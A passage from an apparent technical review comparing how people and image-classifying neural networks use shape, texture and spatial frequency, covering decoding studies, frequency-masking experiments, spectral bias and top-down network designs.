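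The researchers also measured how similarly a model represents two images at each layer. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, images made of the same pieces had the most similar representations. Just past the middle, the representations of images of the same animal began to grow more alike, and by the end shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered more than a shared animal in every layer. The progression from parts to whole objects that researchers once attributed to convolutional networks therefore appeared in this transformer, while ResNet-50 never completed it, despite the wide receptive fields of its late units.

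### Raising shape bias without improving shape

Shape bias correlated only moderately (0.64) with success on the anagrams. Besides training on stylized images, Doshi and colleagues examined training against adversarial perturbations and a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer. Both raised shape bias but did little to improve the configural shape score.

For these comparisons they used a stricter version of shape bias, which also counts the answers that match neither cue. With $n_s$ shape answers and $n_t$ texture answers in $N$ trials, it is

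$$\text{corrected shape bias} = \sqrt{\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}\times\frac{n_s}{N}}$$

Networks A and B in the earlier invented example both had an ordinary shape bias of 22.5%. Their corrected scores would be 18% for A and 6% for B, with B's lower because it gave so few shape answers.

Removing the texture from the background of the conflict images, while leaving the objects and the networks unchanged, substantially raised even the corrected scores across the 86 models. This extends a result that Tartaglini and colleagues found in a smaller group. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as the gain from training on stylized images. Maps of which pixels influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images still highlighted small, texture-rich fragments of the object.

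### Distance and fineness

The distance over which an observer relates features distinguishes people from standard networks better than the contrast between shape and texture does. It explains why VGG-19 still recognized a rearranged camel, and why training on stylized images can change a network's preference but hardly help it with anagrams. It also fits the patch-shuffling results, in which the standard ResNet-50 performed much better with large patches than with small ones. Describing the difference this way avoids arguments over what counts as shape. Farahat and colleagues note that a dog's nose is a local shape, so a network can rely on shape and still ignore the dog's overall shape.

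Distance doesn't obviously explain why VGG-19 did worse with red silhouettes than with black ones. The best transformers come close to people on the anagrams, so distance doesn't mark a fixed difference between people and machines.

Networks' insensitivity to global shape is hard to explain by spatial frequency alone, because fine lines can carry a global outline. If networks missed global shape only because they favour fine detail, they should recognise outline drawings well. But when Baker and colleagues reduced their 40 silhouettes to outlines, the number for which VGG-19 had the correct label among its top five fell from 20 to 3. Unfamiliarity may account for part of the drop, but the outlines contained fine detail that the network couldn't assemble into an object.

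Frequency could still play a part. Blurring a camel with sawtooth edges removes the teeth but keeps the overall shape, so an observer who relied on low frequencies would do well on those pictures, as people did. Rearranging the pieces of an anagram changes the coarse pattern of light and dark but not the detail within each piece. Doshi and colleagues found that the configural shape score had a correlation of 0.83 with the width of the band of frequencies that a model uses to recognise objects, compared with 0.55 for shape bias. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that frequency use is the cause. To explain the results, a preference for certain frequencies would have to affect how well a network relates distant parts, and none of these experiments tested this by changing the preference.

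## Where in the network and when in training shape and texture appear

When a network classifies an object by its texture, it may have failed to detect the object's shape, or it may have detected the shape and then discarded it in its last layers. Early filters could explain the first case but are unlikely to explain the second. To tell the two apart, researchers have tried to decode shape and texture directly from a network's layers, and at different points in its training.

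### Reading shape and texture from a layer

In linear decoding, researchers freeze a trained network, show it pictures, and record the values $z$ that one layer produces. They then train a simple classifier on those values alone. For each class $c$, the classifier learns a set of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and it gives the class a probability of

$$p(c\mid z)=\frac{e^{w_c\cdot z+b_c}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot z+b_j}}$$

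This classifier can only add up weighted values, so if it does well on new pictures, the layer must already contain the information in an accessible form.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this method on the 2018 conflict images. They trained one classifier to identify shape and another to identify texture, each with 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. The classifiers identified 77.9% of the shapes and 65.6% of the textures correctly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Texture was easier to decode late in ResNet-50 (80.9%), but the shape classifier was still correct 66.2% of the time.

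AlexNet's own answers matched the shape in only 19.3% of the conflict images, and ResNet-50's in 15.7%. The networks therefore contained much more information about shape than their answers reflected. Part of the gap arose because the decoding classifiers had trained on about 700 conflict images, while the networks had trained only on photographs.

Some shape information disappears in the layers that produce the class scores. In AlexNet's fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, shape became harder to decode and texture became easier. In ResNet-50, shape decoding fell at the step that averages each feature map over the whole image. This averaging discards feature positions.

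Decoding accuracy can fall from one layer to the next without any training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied synthetic pictures, including large letters made of small ones. From the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, they could decode both the large letter (shape) and the small ones (texture) more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Accuracy for both then fell through the fully connected layers. A high decoding score is therefore weak evidence that training created the information, and AlexNet's loss of shape may partly come from its design. The rise in texture is harder to explain by design, because texture became harder to decode in the untrained network.

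### The influence of the training pictures

Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that texture is not easier than shape for convolutional networks to learn. When shape and texture predicted the label equally well in their synthetic pictures, the trained networks represented shape much more clearly than texture. Shape was also easier to decode than texture before training.

Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from random weights to name either the shape or the texture in conflict images. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small ones, because the two tasks are equally hard in principle. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer pictures and less training for the large ones. A BagNet restricted to 17-pixel patches learned the small letters better, as expected, since no patch can contain a whole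 large letter.

Convolution itself doesn't seem to cause the texture preference either. Hermann and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that replaced every convolutional layer with a form of local attention, whose weights depend on the image's content. Its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version.

Ordinary changes to the training images had larger effects. Standard training uses random crops that cover 8% to 100% of the photograph, resized to the usual input size. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but little outline, so texture is the more reliable cue. Training on center crops instead raised the shape bias of all four networks that Hermann and colleagues tested. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

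They then combined several changes, applying the distortions to a random half of the pictures at first. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
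| Random noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Here the higher shape bias reflects a real increase in shape answers, which more than tripled while the share of answers matching either cue hardly changed (60.1% at the start and 61.6% at the end). Accuracy on sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. Both improvements could still come from local contours.

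Tested separately, noise raised the shape bias to 30.7%, distorted colours to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. If networks preferred texture only because they rely on fine detail, blur should have raised the shape bias more than distorted colours, which leave most of the fine detail in place. Perhaps these changes work by making any surface cue less reliable, whatever its spatial frequency.

### Counting shape and texture dimensions

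Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of each layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They defined shape as an object's silhouette, whatever its class. They used style transfer to repaint each photograph in five textures. A pair of images could then share either a shape (one photograph in two textures) or a texture (two photographs repainted in the same one).

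For each unit $i$, the researchers compared its values for the two members of many such pairs, $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$, by their correlation:

$$\rho_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i^a,z_i^b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i^a)\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i^b)}}$$

Suppose a unit is tested on four pairs of pictures, where the two pictures in each pair have the same shape but different textures. It gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the first pictures and 2, 1, 4 and 3 for the second. The covariance is 0.75 and both variances are 1.25, so the correlation $\rho_i$ is 0.6. The unit's value therefore depends partly on something that stays the same when the texture changes. If the values follow a normal distribution, the two pictures' values share at least $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho_i^2)$ bits of information, which is 0.32 bits in this example.

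Summing the correlations of all units in a layer gives one score for shape and one for texture. A third score, equal to the number of units, represents everything else. A softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities in linear decoding, converts the three scores into shares of the layer.

Islam and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with one trained on stylized images. ResNet-50 has five groups of layers, called stages.

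| Stage | Shape, photographs | Texture, photographs | Shape, stylized | Texture, stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

These two types of training produce opposite preferences, with shape biases of 22% and 81%, but the shares of shape and texture in the first three stages are nearly identical. If the shares are a fair measure, the difference in preference arises later in the network, which is a serious problem for an explanation based on early filters.

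A weaker version of the explanation could still be true. The early layers of all convolutional networks might produce a mix that favours texture, which later layers can then correct or leave unchanged. That would help to explain how standard networks differ from people, but not how they differ from one another.

AlexNet shows a similar pattern. In the version trained on photographs, the shape share fell from 21.7% at the end of the convolutional layers to 18.0% in the second fully connected layer, while the texture share rose from 23.8% to 30.6%. In the version trained on stylized images, the shape share was nearly the same at both points (25.4% and 26.0%). Both versions have the same design, so the loss of shape in the fully connected layers must depend at least partly on training.

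### What the shares can't show

The softmax gives shape a positive share however low its score is, so a share of 12.5% doesn't mean that one early filter in eight detects silhouettes. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches can't detect any silhouette larger than a patch, yet it still has a shape share of 13.5% in its last stage, not far below ResNet-50's 17.0%. The two pictures in a same-shape pair also come from one photograph, so their backgrounds and short contours match as well as their silhouettes.

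The method may therefore not be sensitive enough to detect differences between early layers. Even if its estimates are accurate, two layers with equal shares of shape and texture dimensions can have different filters. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on choices such as the baseline score. The method gives 692 texture dimensions in ResNet-50's last stage, while an older method based on labelled textures, materials and colours gives 499.

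The units ranked highest for shape do not seem to be specialised for it either. The researchers removed units from the network trained on stylized images and tested how well a small add-on network could still outline objects. Removing the 300 units ranked highest for texture worsened the outlines more than removing the 300 ranked highest for shape.

Islam and colleagues used the add-on network to locate shape in a second way. They froze each network and trained the add-on to mark which pixels belonged to an object. They scored it by the overlap between the marked area and the true one, as a percentage of the area covered by either. With a single-layer add-on, the scores for ResNet-50's five stages were 44.7, 52.7, 59.6, 70.8 and 70.6. When the add-on also had to label each pixel with the right class, the scores were 4.6, 6.4, 10.9, 33.9 and 50.9.

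The stage 1 score of 44.7 on the first task is little evidence that training added shape information, because the last stage of an untrained ResNet-50 scored 48.0. Islam and colleagues nevertheless describe the amount of shape in the early stages as surprising. The middle stages are more informative, because they contain a good deal of information about where an object is long before the network can identify it.

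Stylized training increased the share of the last stage devoted to shape but didn't improve the silhouettes. With a three-layer add-on and ordinary photographs, the network trained on stylized images scored 76.4, compared with 79.8 for the standard network.

### Evidence for earlier changes

*The Shape of Events* partly supports and partly complicates the idea that the difference arises late. The researchers trained a ResNet-34 to match both the correct labels and the answers of a teacher network. The teacher had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so emphasises edges. Shape bias rose from 21% to 38%, while the average smoothness of the first-layer filters stayed almost the same. Islam's results also showed a change in preference without a matching change in the first layer.

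A second student learned only from the teacher's answers. Its shape bias rose further, to 49%, and its first-layer filters, including the edge detectors and colour filters, became much smoother. So early filters can change along with shape bias. However, the second student also trained on less heavily altered pictures, which might have affected its filters.

The researchers then looked for the layers in which the two students resembled each other. For each filter in one network, they found the most similar filter in the other and averaged the similarities, where 1 means identical. In the first layer, every pair of networks was about equally similar. In the next group of layers, the students' similarity to each other was 0.161, while their similarities to the standard network were 0.142 and 0.135. The difference disappeared in the last two groups.

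*The Shape of Events* therefore places the structural change mainly in the early layers, just after the first one. But the differences are small, and comparing filters one by one can miss changes in later layers, because two networks can compute the same thing with differently arranged filters and deep layers have far more possible arrangements. This result and Islam's can both be right, since Islam's shares measure what the units respond to and this method compares the weights themselves.

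### When shape becomes readable

Networks learn to locate objects early in training. Islam and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 every five epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training pictures. After 10 of 90 epochs, the add-on network's silhouette score was 77.1, or 97% of its final value of 79.4. That percentage overstates the effect of training, because an untrained ResNet-50 with a three-layer add-on scored 58.0. Relative to that baseline, the network had made about 89% of its eventual gain. The score for labelling each pixel with its class was 52.9 at epoch 10 and 60.0 at the end of training.

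Texture seems to influence the answers even earlier. Hermann and colleagues found that Inception-ResNet v2's texture answers on the conflict images peaked very early in training and then became less frequent. Islam and colleagues likewise found that the last stage of ResNet-50 was most sensitive to texture at the start of training, and that its shape share then grew. Much of that growth came after silhouettes were already easy to read, so information about shape may be available well before the network makes much use of it.

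The tests are too far apart to show which cue a network learns first. ImageNet has nearly 1.3 million training images, so ten epochs amount to about 13 million image presentations. A network could learn a great deal before the first test at five epochs.

The balance between texture and shape can also shift back and forth during training. In *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) applied Islam's method to a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the labels deliberately scrambled. The shape share fell until epoch 12, rose until epoch 41, and then fell again. Error on new pictures followed the same course, so the network was getting worse while its shape share was growing. The correlation between the two was 0.90 in the first period and 0.77 in the second, with no clear relationship after that.

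This network had already trained on ImageNet, so the first fall came after it had learned visual features. Iwase and colleagues also found similar but smaller swings when they started from random weights. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, the correlation over the first two periods was only 0.13. So a rising shape share is an unreliable sign of progress, at least on small images.

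### Spectral bias concerns a different kind of frequency

Neural networks tend to learn low-frequency functions first, a tendency known as spectral bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes the basic setting, in which a network fits a curve by learning to produce one number from another. If the curve is a slow wave with fast ripples on top, the network fits the slow wave first.

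According to *Spectral methods* (2026), Rahaman and colleagues estimated the frequencies in a network's output and found that the low frequencies matched the target before the high ones did. At about the same time, Xu and colleagues split the remaining error into low and high frequencies and reached a similar conclusion.

A later theory explains the effect for some types of network. It breaks the error into components, each of which shrinks at its own rate $\lambda_k$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the error in component $k$ after time $t$ is

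$$\varepsilon_k(t)=\varepsilon_k(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}$$

Suppose the rate is 1 for a slow wave and 0.1 for a fast one. When $\eta t$ reaches 3, the error has fallen to 5% of its initial value for the slow wave and 74% for the fast one.

For an image classifier, the input is an entire picture, which consists of 150,528 numbers for a colour image 224 pixels wide. Spectral bias then concerns how rapidly a class score changes as one picture gradually turns into another, not the width of the stripes in either picture. Two invented scores show the difference:

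- **A smooth function of fine detail:** multiply alternate columns of pixels by +1 and −1, then add everything up. This score responds to the finest stripes the image can hold, but it rises steadily as they become stronger.
- **A rapidly varying function of coarse information:** take the average brightness of the picture, and let the score rise and fall a hundred times between black and white. This score ignores all detail, but a tiny change in brightness can reverse it.

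Spectral bias implies that the first score is easier to learn, although it depends entirely on fine detail.

The two kinds of frequency coincide when a network's output is an image. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) cites evidence that deep convolutional networks fit the low spatial frequencies of such data first. In *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026), an image generator trained with a common objective produced too much low-frequency content and too little high-frequency content. These findings don't directly apply to classifiers, because a classifier outputs a list of class scores, which has no spatial frequencies.

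The content of photographs is a reason, separate from spectral bias, to expect some coarse-to-fine learning in classifiers. Chowers and Weiss found that first-layer filters adapt first to the strongest components of the training images, and in photographs those are the coarse ones. Spectral bias depends instead on the function being learned.

### Tests on real images

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured which spatial frequencies trained classifiers depend on. Their tasks included recognising tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground, which have little or no characteristic shape. They removed one narrow band of frequencies at a time from the test images and recorded the loss of accuracy. ResNet-50 depended mostly on a few of the lowest bands. The researchers attribute this to background features such as shading and camera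 effects.

When Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequency bands from both the training and the test pictures, accuracy rose by up to 10%, so the low frequencies weren't the most useful ones. A network can thus rely on coarse information even in a texture task. This fits the idea that coarse information is easier to learn, but the researchers tested the networks after training, so they didn't observe whether the networks learned it first.

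Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, observed an order in learning. They separated the amplitude (strength) of each wave in a picture from its phase, which determines where its crests fall. Edges appear where the crests of many waves line up, so phases carry most of the visible structure. Combining the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph produces an image that looks like a noisy bird.

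A simple two-layer network without convolution was trained to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. It was tested on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases had been swapped between the two classes. Early in training, the network did about equally well on both, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later, it did worse on the swapped patches than on the ordinary ones, which shows that it had begun to use phases.

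Amplitudes also affect how quickly a network can learn from phases. For one simplified network, Ricci and colleagues proved that when all waves are equally strong on average, the number of examples needed to learn from phases alone grows roughly as the cube of the number of pixels, so doubling the pixels multiplies the examples needed by about eight. In photographs, low-frequency waves are much stronger than high-frequency ones. The researchers' calculations suggest that this difference in strength can reduce the growth to nearly linear if the informative phase belongs to one of the strong waves.

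Experiments with a ResNet-18 and ImageNet pictures agreed with the theory. Making all amplitudes equal slowed learning. Giving every picture the same natural-looking amplitudes sped it up, even though the amplitudes could no longer help distinguish the classes. Strong coarse waves may therefore help a network learn about edges even when they don't help identify the object.

The ResNet-18 experiment measured only the speed of learning, so it does not show whether deep convolutional networks also use amplitudes before phases. In the two-layer network's task, both classes were textures, and when the network switched to phases, it began using finer statistics of a surface rather than the outline of an object. Ricci and colleagues also distinguish their result from a bias towards low frequencies, since every wave, coarse or fine, has both an amplitude and a phase.

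## Which spatial frequencies people and networks use

To find out which spatial frequencies an observer uses, researchers can remove a band of frequencies from a picture or add noise within that band. Removing the band shows whether the observer can recognize the picture without it. Adding noise shows whether the observer uses the band when it is available, because noise at frequencies the observer doesn't use should do little harm. Harvey Fletcher developed the noise method, called critical-band masking, in 1940 to study hearing, and vision researchers later used it to study how people recognize letters.

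### Measuring a band with noise

Subramanian and colleagues applied critical-band masking to photographs of objects from 16 everyday categories. They converted the photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20%, so that even strong noise would rarely push a pixel beyond black or white. Then they added random noise in one of seven frequency bands, at one of four strengths (0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1). Fourteen people categorised 1,100 of these pictures online, with no time limit, and 76 networks did the same task. Each combination of band and strength had only about 30 pictures.

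Suppose that, with noise in the band centred on 28 cycles per image, an observer is right 85% of the time at noise strength 0.02, 70% at 0.04, 40% at 0.08 and 15% at 0.16. The threshold for this band is 0.08, the weakest noise that brings accuracy below 50%. A low threshold means that a little noise is enough to prevent recognition, so the observer relies heavily on the band.

The researchers coded thresholds of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 as 4, 3, 2 and 1, and used 0 where even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%. They numbered the bands from $x = 0$ (1.75 cycles per image) to $x = 6$ (112 cycles) and fitted a bell curve to the codes:

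$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The width of the curve at half its height is $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$ octaves, and its centre is $1.75 \times 2^{\mu}$ cycles per image. For the average of the 14 people, the best fit was $A = 4$, $\mu = 4.5$ and $\sigma = 0.42$. These values give a width of about one octave and a centre of 39.6 cycles per image, so the human band runs from 28 to 56 cycles per image.

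### One octave for people, about four for many networks

The networks' bands were between 2.3 and 6.0 octaves wide. Subramanian and colleagues summarise this as two to four times the human width, although the widest was nearly six times. ResNet-50's band was centred at 39 cycles per image, almost the same as people's, so the network is not tuned to finer detail than people are. But its band was 4.0 octaves wide, so noise harms it over a much wider range, from about 10 cycles per image to beyond the finest stripes an image can hold, including coarse noise that people can ignore.

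The data only loosely constrain the one-octave width. The fitted curve has a height of about 2 at the two bands where noise affected people most, 28 and 56 cycles, and is close to zero everywhere else. Two equal points can't determine both the height and the width of a bell curve. A lower curve 1.4 octaves wide passes through the same two points and reaches only 0.12 at the neighbouring bands. When the researchers fitted a curve to each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves (standard deviation 0.54). Every network's band was still wider than that.

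The method is also coarse for networks. It allows so few possible thresholds that ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101 had exactly the same curve. The method could not test another 12 networks because they scored below 50% on the grey, low-contrast pictures even without noise. These included AlexNet and all three BagNets, which would have been a useful test of whether networks limited to small patches have unusual bands.

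### The correlation with shape bias

Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Across the 76 networks, bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias. A linear model that also included the centre of the band and the peak noise sensitivity explained 51%. People fit the trend, with the narrowest band and the highest shape bias.

That correlation is substantial, given that none of the three numbers measures shape. But peak noise sensitivity, which comes from the height of the curve, measures how little noise is enough to disrupt recognition in the most sensitive band, so it describes general fragility more than which frequencies a network uses. The networks also differed in design, size and training data, any of which could affect both noise tolerance and shape bias.

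Comparisons between networks with the same architecture weaken the case for a causal link between bandwidth and shape bias. Subramanian and colleagues measured a band 3.7 octaves wide in a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, only slightly narrower than the standard version's 4.0. Yet its shape bias is 81%, compared with 22% for the standard version, so the width of the band can hardly explain the difference.

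Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the test on their 48 ResNet-50 networks with a more careful procedure. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures in every condition, scored answers against all 1,000 labels, and measured each network's accuracy relative to its own score without noise. This last change matters because a network that is poor at low-contrast pictures can otherwise appear sensitive to noise at every frequency. Their widths are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they can be compared with each other:

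| Training of ResNet-50 | Width of band (octaves) | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7 | 21% |
| A newer recipe | 3.9 | 17% |
| Against large adversarial perturbations | 7.9 | 69% |

The newer recipe lowered shape bias even though it narrowed the band, and adversarial training raised shape bias while widening the band. Both results contradict the idea that a narrow band produces a shape preference, though the correlation across different designs may still reflect a real relationship.

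### Why shape is not simply low frequency

In the masking experiment, people's average accuracy stayed above 50% even under the strongest noise in the four coarsest bands, from 1.75 to 14 cycles per image. Coarse noise did not impair them most. Researchers often treat low frequencies as shape and high frequencies as texture, which would predict the opposite, because people nearly always choose shape in conflict images.

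The human band covers the fifth and sixth of the seven bands tested, although it is usually described as a middle band. In a picture 224 pixels wide, its light-dark cycles are four to eight pixels across. Cycles this size are about right for showing the edge of an elephant's ear, but far too fine to show the elephant's body as a single blob. But fine lines can trace a global outline, as in a line drawing, so people could use these frequencies and still recognise objects by global shape.

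Texture perception does depend heavily on high frequencies, though not for the reason the simple division suggests. *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies* (Lieber, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defined texture as an image made of elements that repeat, possibly with variation. Three observers, two of whom were also authors, had to tell synthetic textures from noise matched to them in strength at each frequency. Their performance depended mainly on the finer frequencies. But the researchers calculated that the images also contained more useful information at those frequencies, and the observers extracted it about equally efficiently from coarse and fine bands.

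Lieber and colleagues also filtered photographs of natural scenes and observed that the higher bands showed more of the scene's structure. Fine detail can thus be the better source of information about both texture and shape. A simple split into low and high frequencies may hide other differences too. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) also steered networks towards the human band. They caution against the simple split because neighbouring bands related to robustness in opposite ways.

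### Animals and vehicles in filtered pictures

Filtering experiments give a different result about which frequencies people can use. De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, showed 14 people pictures of natural scenes for 800 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained an animal or a vehicle. Some pictures had high frequencies removed and others had low frequencies removed, to varying degrees. Four convolutional networks, trained on ImageNet and then on 3,130 pictures of animals and vehicles, did the same task.

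The researchers estimated the cutoff at which each observer was right 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their published thresholds match the cutoffs they tested only if the numbers are base-2 logarithms, so the table treats them as such and converts them to cycles per image. Lower numbers are better in the first column, because the observer can manage with coarser information, and higher numbers are better in the other two.

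| Observer | Nothing finer than | Nothing coarser than | Nothing coarser than, whitened pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 65 | Not tested |
| DenseNet-201 | 18 | 13 | 38 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 11 | 38 |
| VGG-16 | 21 | 14 | 36 |
| AlexNet | 35 | 11 | 22 |

People could do the task using only frequencies below 11 cycles per image, or only those above 65. Neither range includes any of the 28–56 band that masking identified. The two results are compatible, because noise in a band can disrupt recognition even when people could manage without that band. Telling animals from vehicles is also easier than choosing among 16 categories. Subramanian and colleagues note that masking and filtering give different results in people. The human band is therefore best understood as the frequencies people depend on when a whole picture is available, not the only ones they can use.

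The networks needed more information than people in both conditions, but the gap was far larger when only fine detail remained. In that case, ResNet-50 needed all frequencies above about 11 cycles per image, a cutoff about two and a half octaves lower than the one for people. This fits poorly with the idea that networks do badly because they prefer fine detail. All four networks also tended to disagree with people about individual pictures in one of the high-pass conditions.

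De Cesarei and colleagues suspected that the networks had difficulty with fine detail because fine components are much weaker than coarse ones in photographs. They therefore whitened the pictures, evening out the strength of their frequencies much as the retina is thought to do. They trained the networks further on whitened pictures and tested them on whitened, filtered ones. Most of the difficulty disappeared, although the networks did slightly worse with coarse information. The networks' designs evidently did not prevent them from using fine detail.

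Whitening had almost no effect on a third kind of damage, in which the researchers partly randomised the phases of each picture's waves. People tolerated about 58% randomisation before falling to 80% accuracy, while the networks tolerated only 34% to 43%. Randomising the phases doesn't change the strength of each frequency, so this gap concerns phase.

### Larger and newer models

Band width varies among artificial networks. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, applied the masking test to more than 1,200 models, including many transformers. Bands tended to be narrower in larger models and in models trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. Several models came close to the human width, and one transformer, a version of BEiT-V2, matched the human curve. The claim that networks' bands are two to four times wider than people's therefore describes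 the 76 networks in the 2023 test better than networks in general.

Narrower bands were associated with better recognition of sketches, silhouettes and distorted pictures. The correlation between band width and accuracy was −0.4, while the correlation between shape bias and accuracy was only 0.13. Band width accounts for just 16% of the variance in accuracy, although Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues call the correlation strong.

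A more serious challenge concerns the band of frequencies that people use. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred test pictures before giving them to a large OpenCLIP transformer, without retraining it. Its shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, the same as people's. Its error consistency, which measures how often two observers get the same pictures wrong beyond chance, rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.43 between people. When the researchers used a program to find the filter that best matched people's errors, that filter also kept mainly low frequencies.

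The model behaved most like people with a Gaussian blur whose spread was $s = 2.5$ pixels. A Gaussian blur multiplies the strength of a wave with $f$ cycles per pixel by $e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 f^2}$. In a picture 224 pixels wide, this blur leaves 62% of the strength at 14 cycles per image, 15% at 28 and less than 0.1% at 56. It therefore removes nearly all of the band that people appeared to depend on in the 2023 experiment.

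Viewing conditions probably account for much of this conflict. People in Wolff's comparison saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, at three degrees of visual angle. Wolff and colleagues argue that at such short exposures the eye and early visual system pass mostly coarse information, and that the best blur approximates this loss of fine detail. With longer viewing, sensitivity peaks at middle frequencies, and participants in the masking experiment had unlimited time. Part of the gain in error consistency may also come from the model's lower accuracy. Blur reduced its accuracy on the benchmark's distorted pictures from 78% to 72%, the same as the human average, and two observers can agree more closely about errors when they make the same number of them.

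Brain recordings support a narrow human band but put it at a lower frequency. In *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) scanned ten people as they looked at noisy pictures, and trained a program to identify the pictures from their brain activity. Noise disrupted the program over a band about two octaves wide, centred on 19 cycles per image, in every area from the first stage of the visual cortex to a late one involved in recognising objects. But noise alone produced a response over a range that widened from two octaves to five along the same route. The team also revised the width of the behavioural band to 1.5 octaves, which makes a typical network's four-octave band less than three times as wide.

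The centre of the band changes with picture size, in both cycles per image and cycles per degree. The range of 28 to 56 cycles is therefore specific to the conditions of the 2023 experiment.

The brain results also bear on whether early filters can determine what a later decision relies on. Subramanian, Tünçok and their co-authors suggest that the first cortical stage sets the width of the human band and that later stages make recognition more tolerant of noise. They attribute the band's narrowness to the visual system rather than the pictures, because an ideal observer would use every available frequency. If they are right, early filtering constrains recognition in people. The evidence from networks suggests otherwise for them, because training changed both the width of ResNet-50's band and its shape bias without a change in its design, and the two did not change together.

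## Networks built or trained to take coarse information first

Most evidence linking a network's frequency use to its shape bias is correlational. A more direct test is to make a network use coarse information first, either in its layers or during training, and check whether it relies more on shape. Several groups have built or trained such networks, but most measured resistance to blur and noise, and only some measured shape bias.

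### Reversing the order of the layers

Lelekas, Tomen and colleagues (2020), in *Top-Down Networks*, reversed the usual order of processing across layers. A top-down network receives three copies of a picture, at full size and at two smaller sizes, with blurring before each reduction. It processes them in this order:

1. The first layers filter the smallest copy.
2. The network enlarges the resulting feature maps, which adds positions but no new detail.
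3. It combines the enlarged maps with the next larger copy and filters the result.
4. It does the same with the full-size copy, then classifies the picture.

Units in the first layer of a top-down network cover a wide area of the image because that layer filters a shrunken copy of it. In the researchers' example, units in an ordinary network cover 3 pixels in each direction after the first layer and 18 after the last. In the top-down version, they cover $12\sigma + 10$ pixels after the first layer, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the blur, so they reach 18 pixels when $\sigma$ is only two-thirds of a pixel. But the last merge also brings in signals that cover just 3 pixels, which gives fine local detail a very short route to the output.

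On handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, the top-down networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and sometimes more so. But they also had more weights (528,000 instead of 468,000 for ResNet32, and 3.4 million instead of 970,000 for another design), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of processing order.

To test robustness, Lelekas and colleagues increased various kinds of distortion until each network made a mistake. The top-down networks tolerated more noise and blur, but no more spatial distortion. Some of the benefit comes from the blurring itself, because shrinking a blurred picture averages away much of the noise. They then distorted only one of the three copies at a time. With clothing and CIFAR-10, the networks were most vulnerable to distortion in the full-size copy, which enters last, so fine detail could still override the information from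 the coarse copies.

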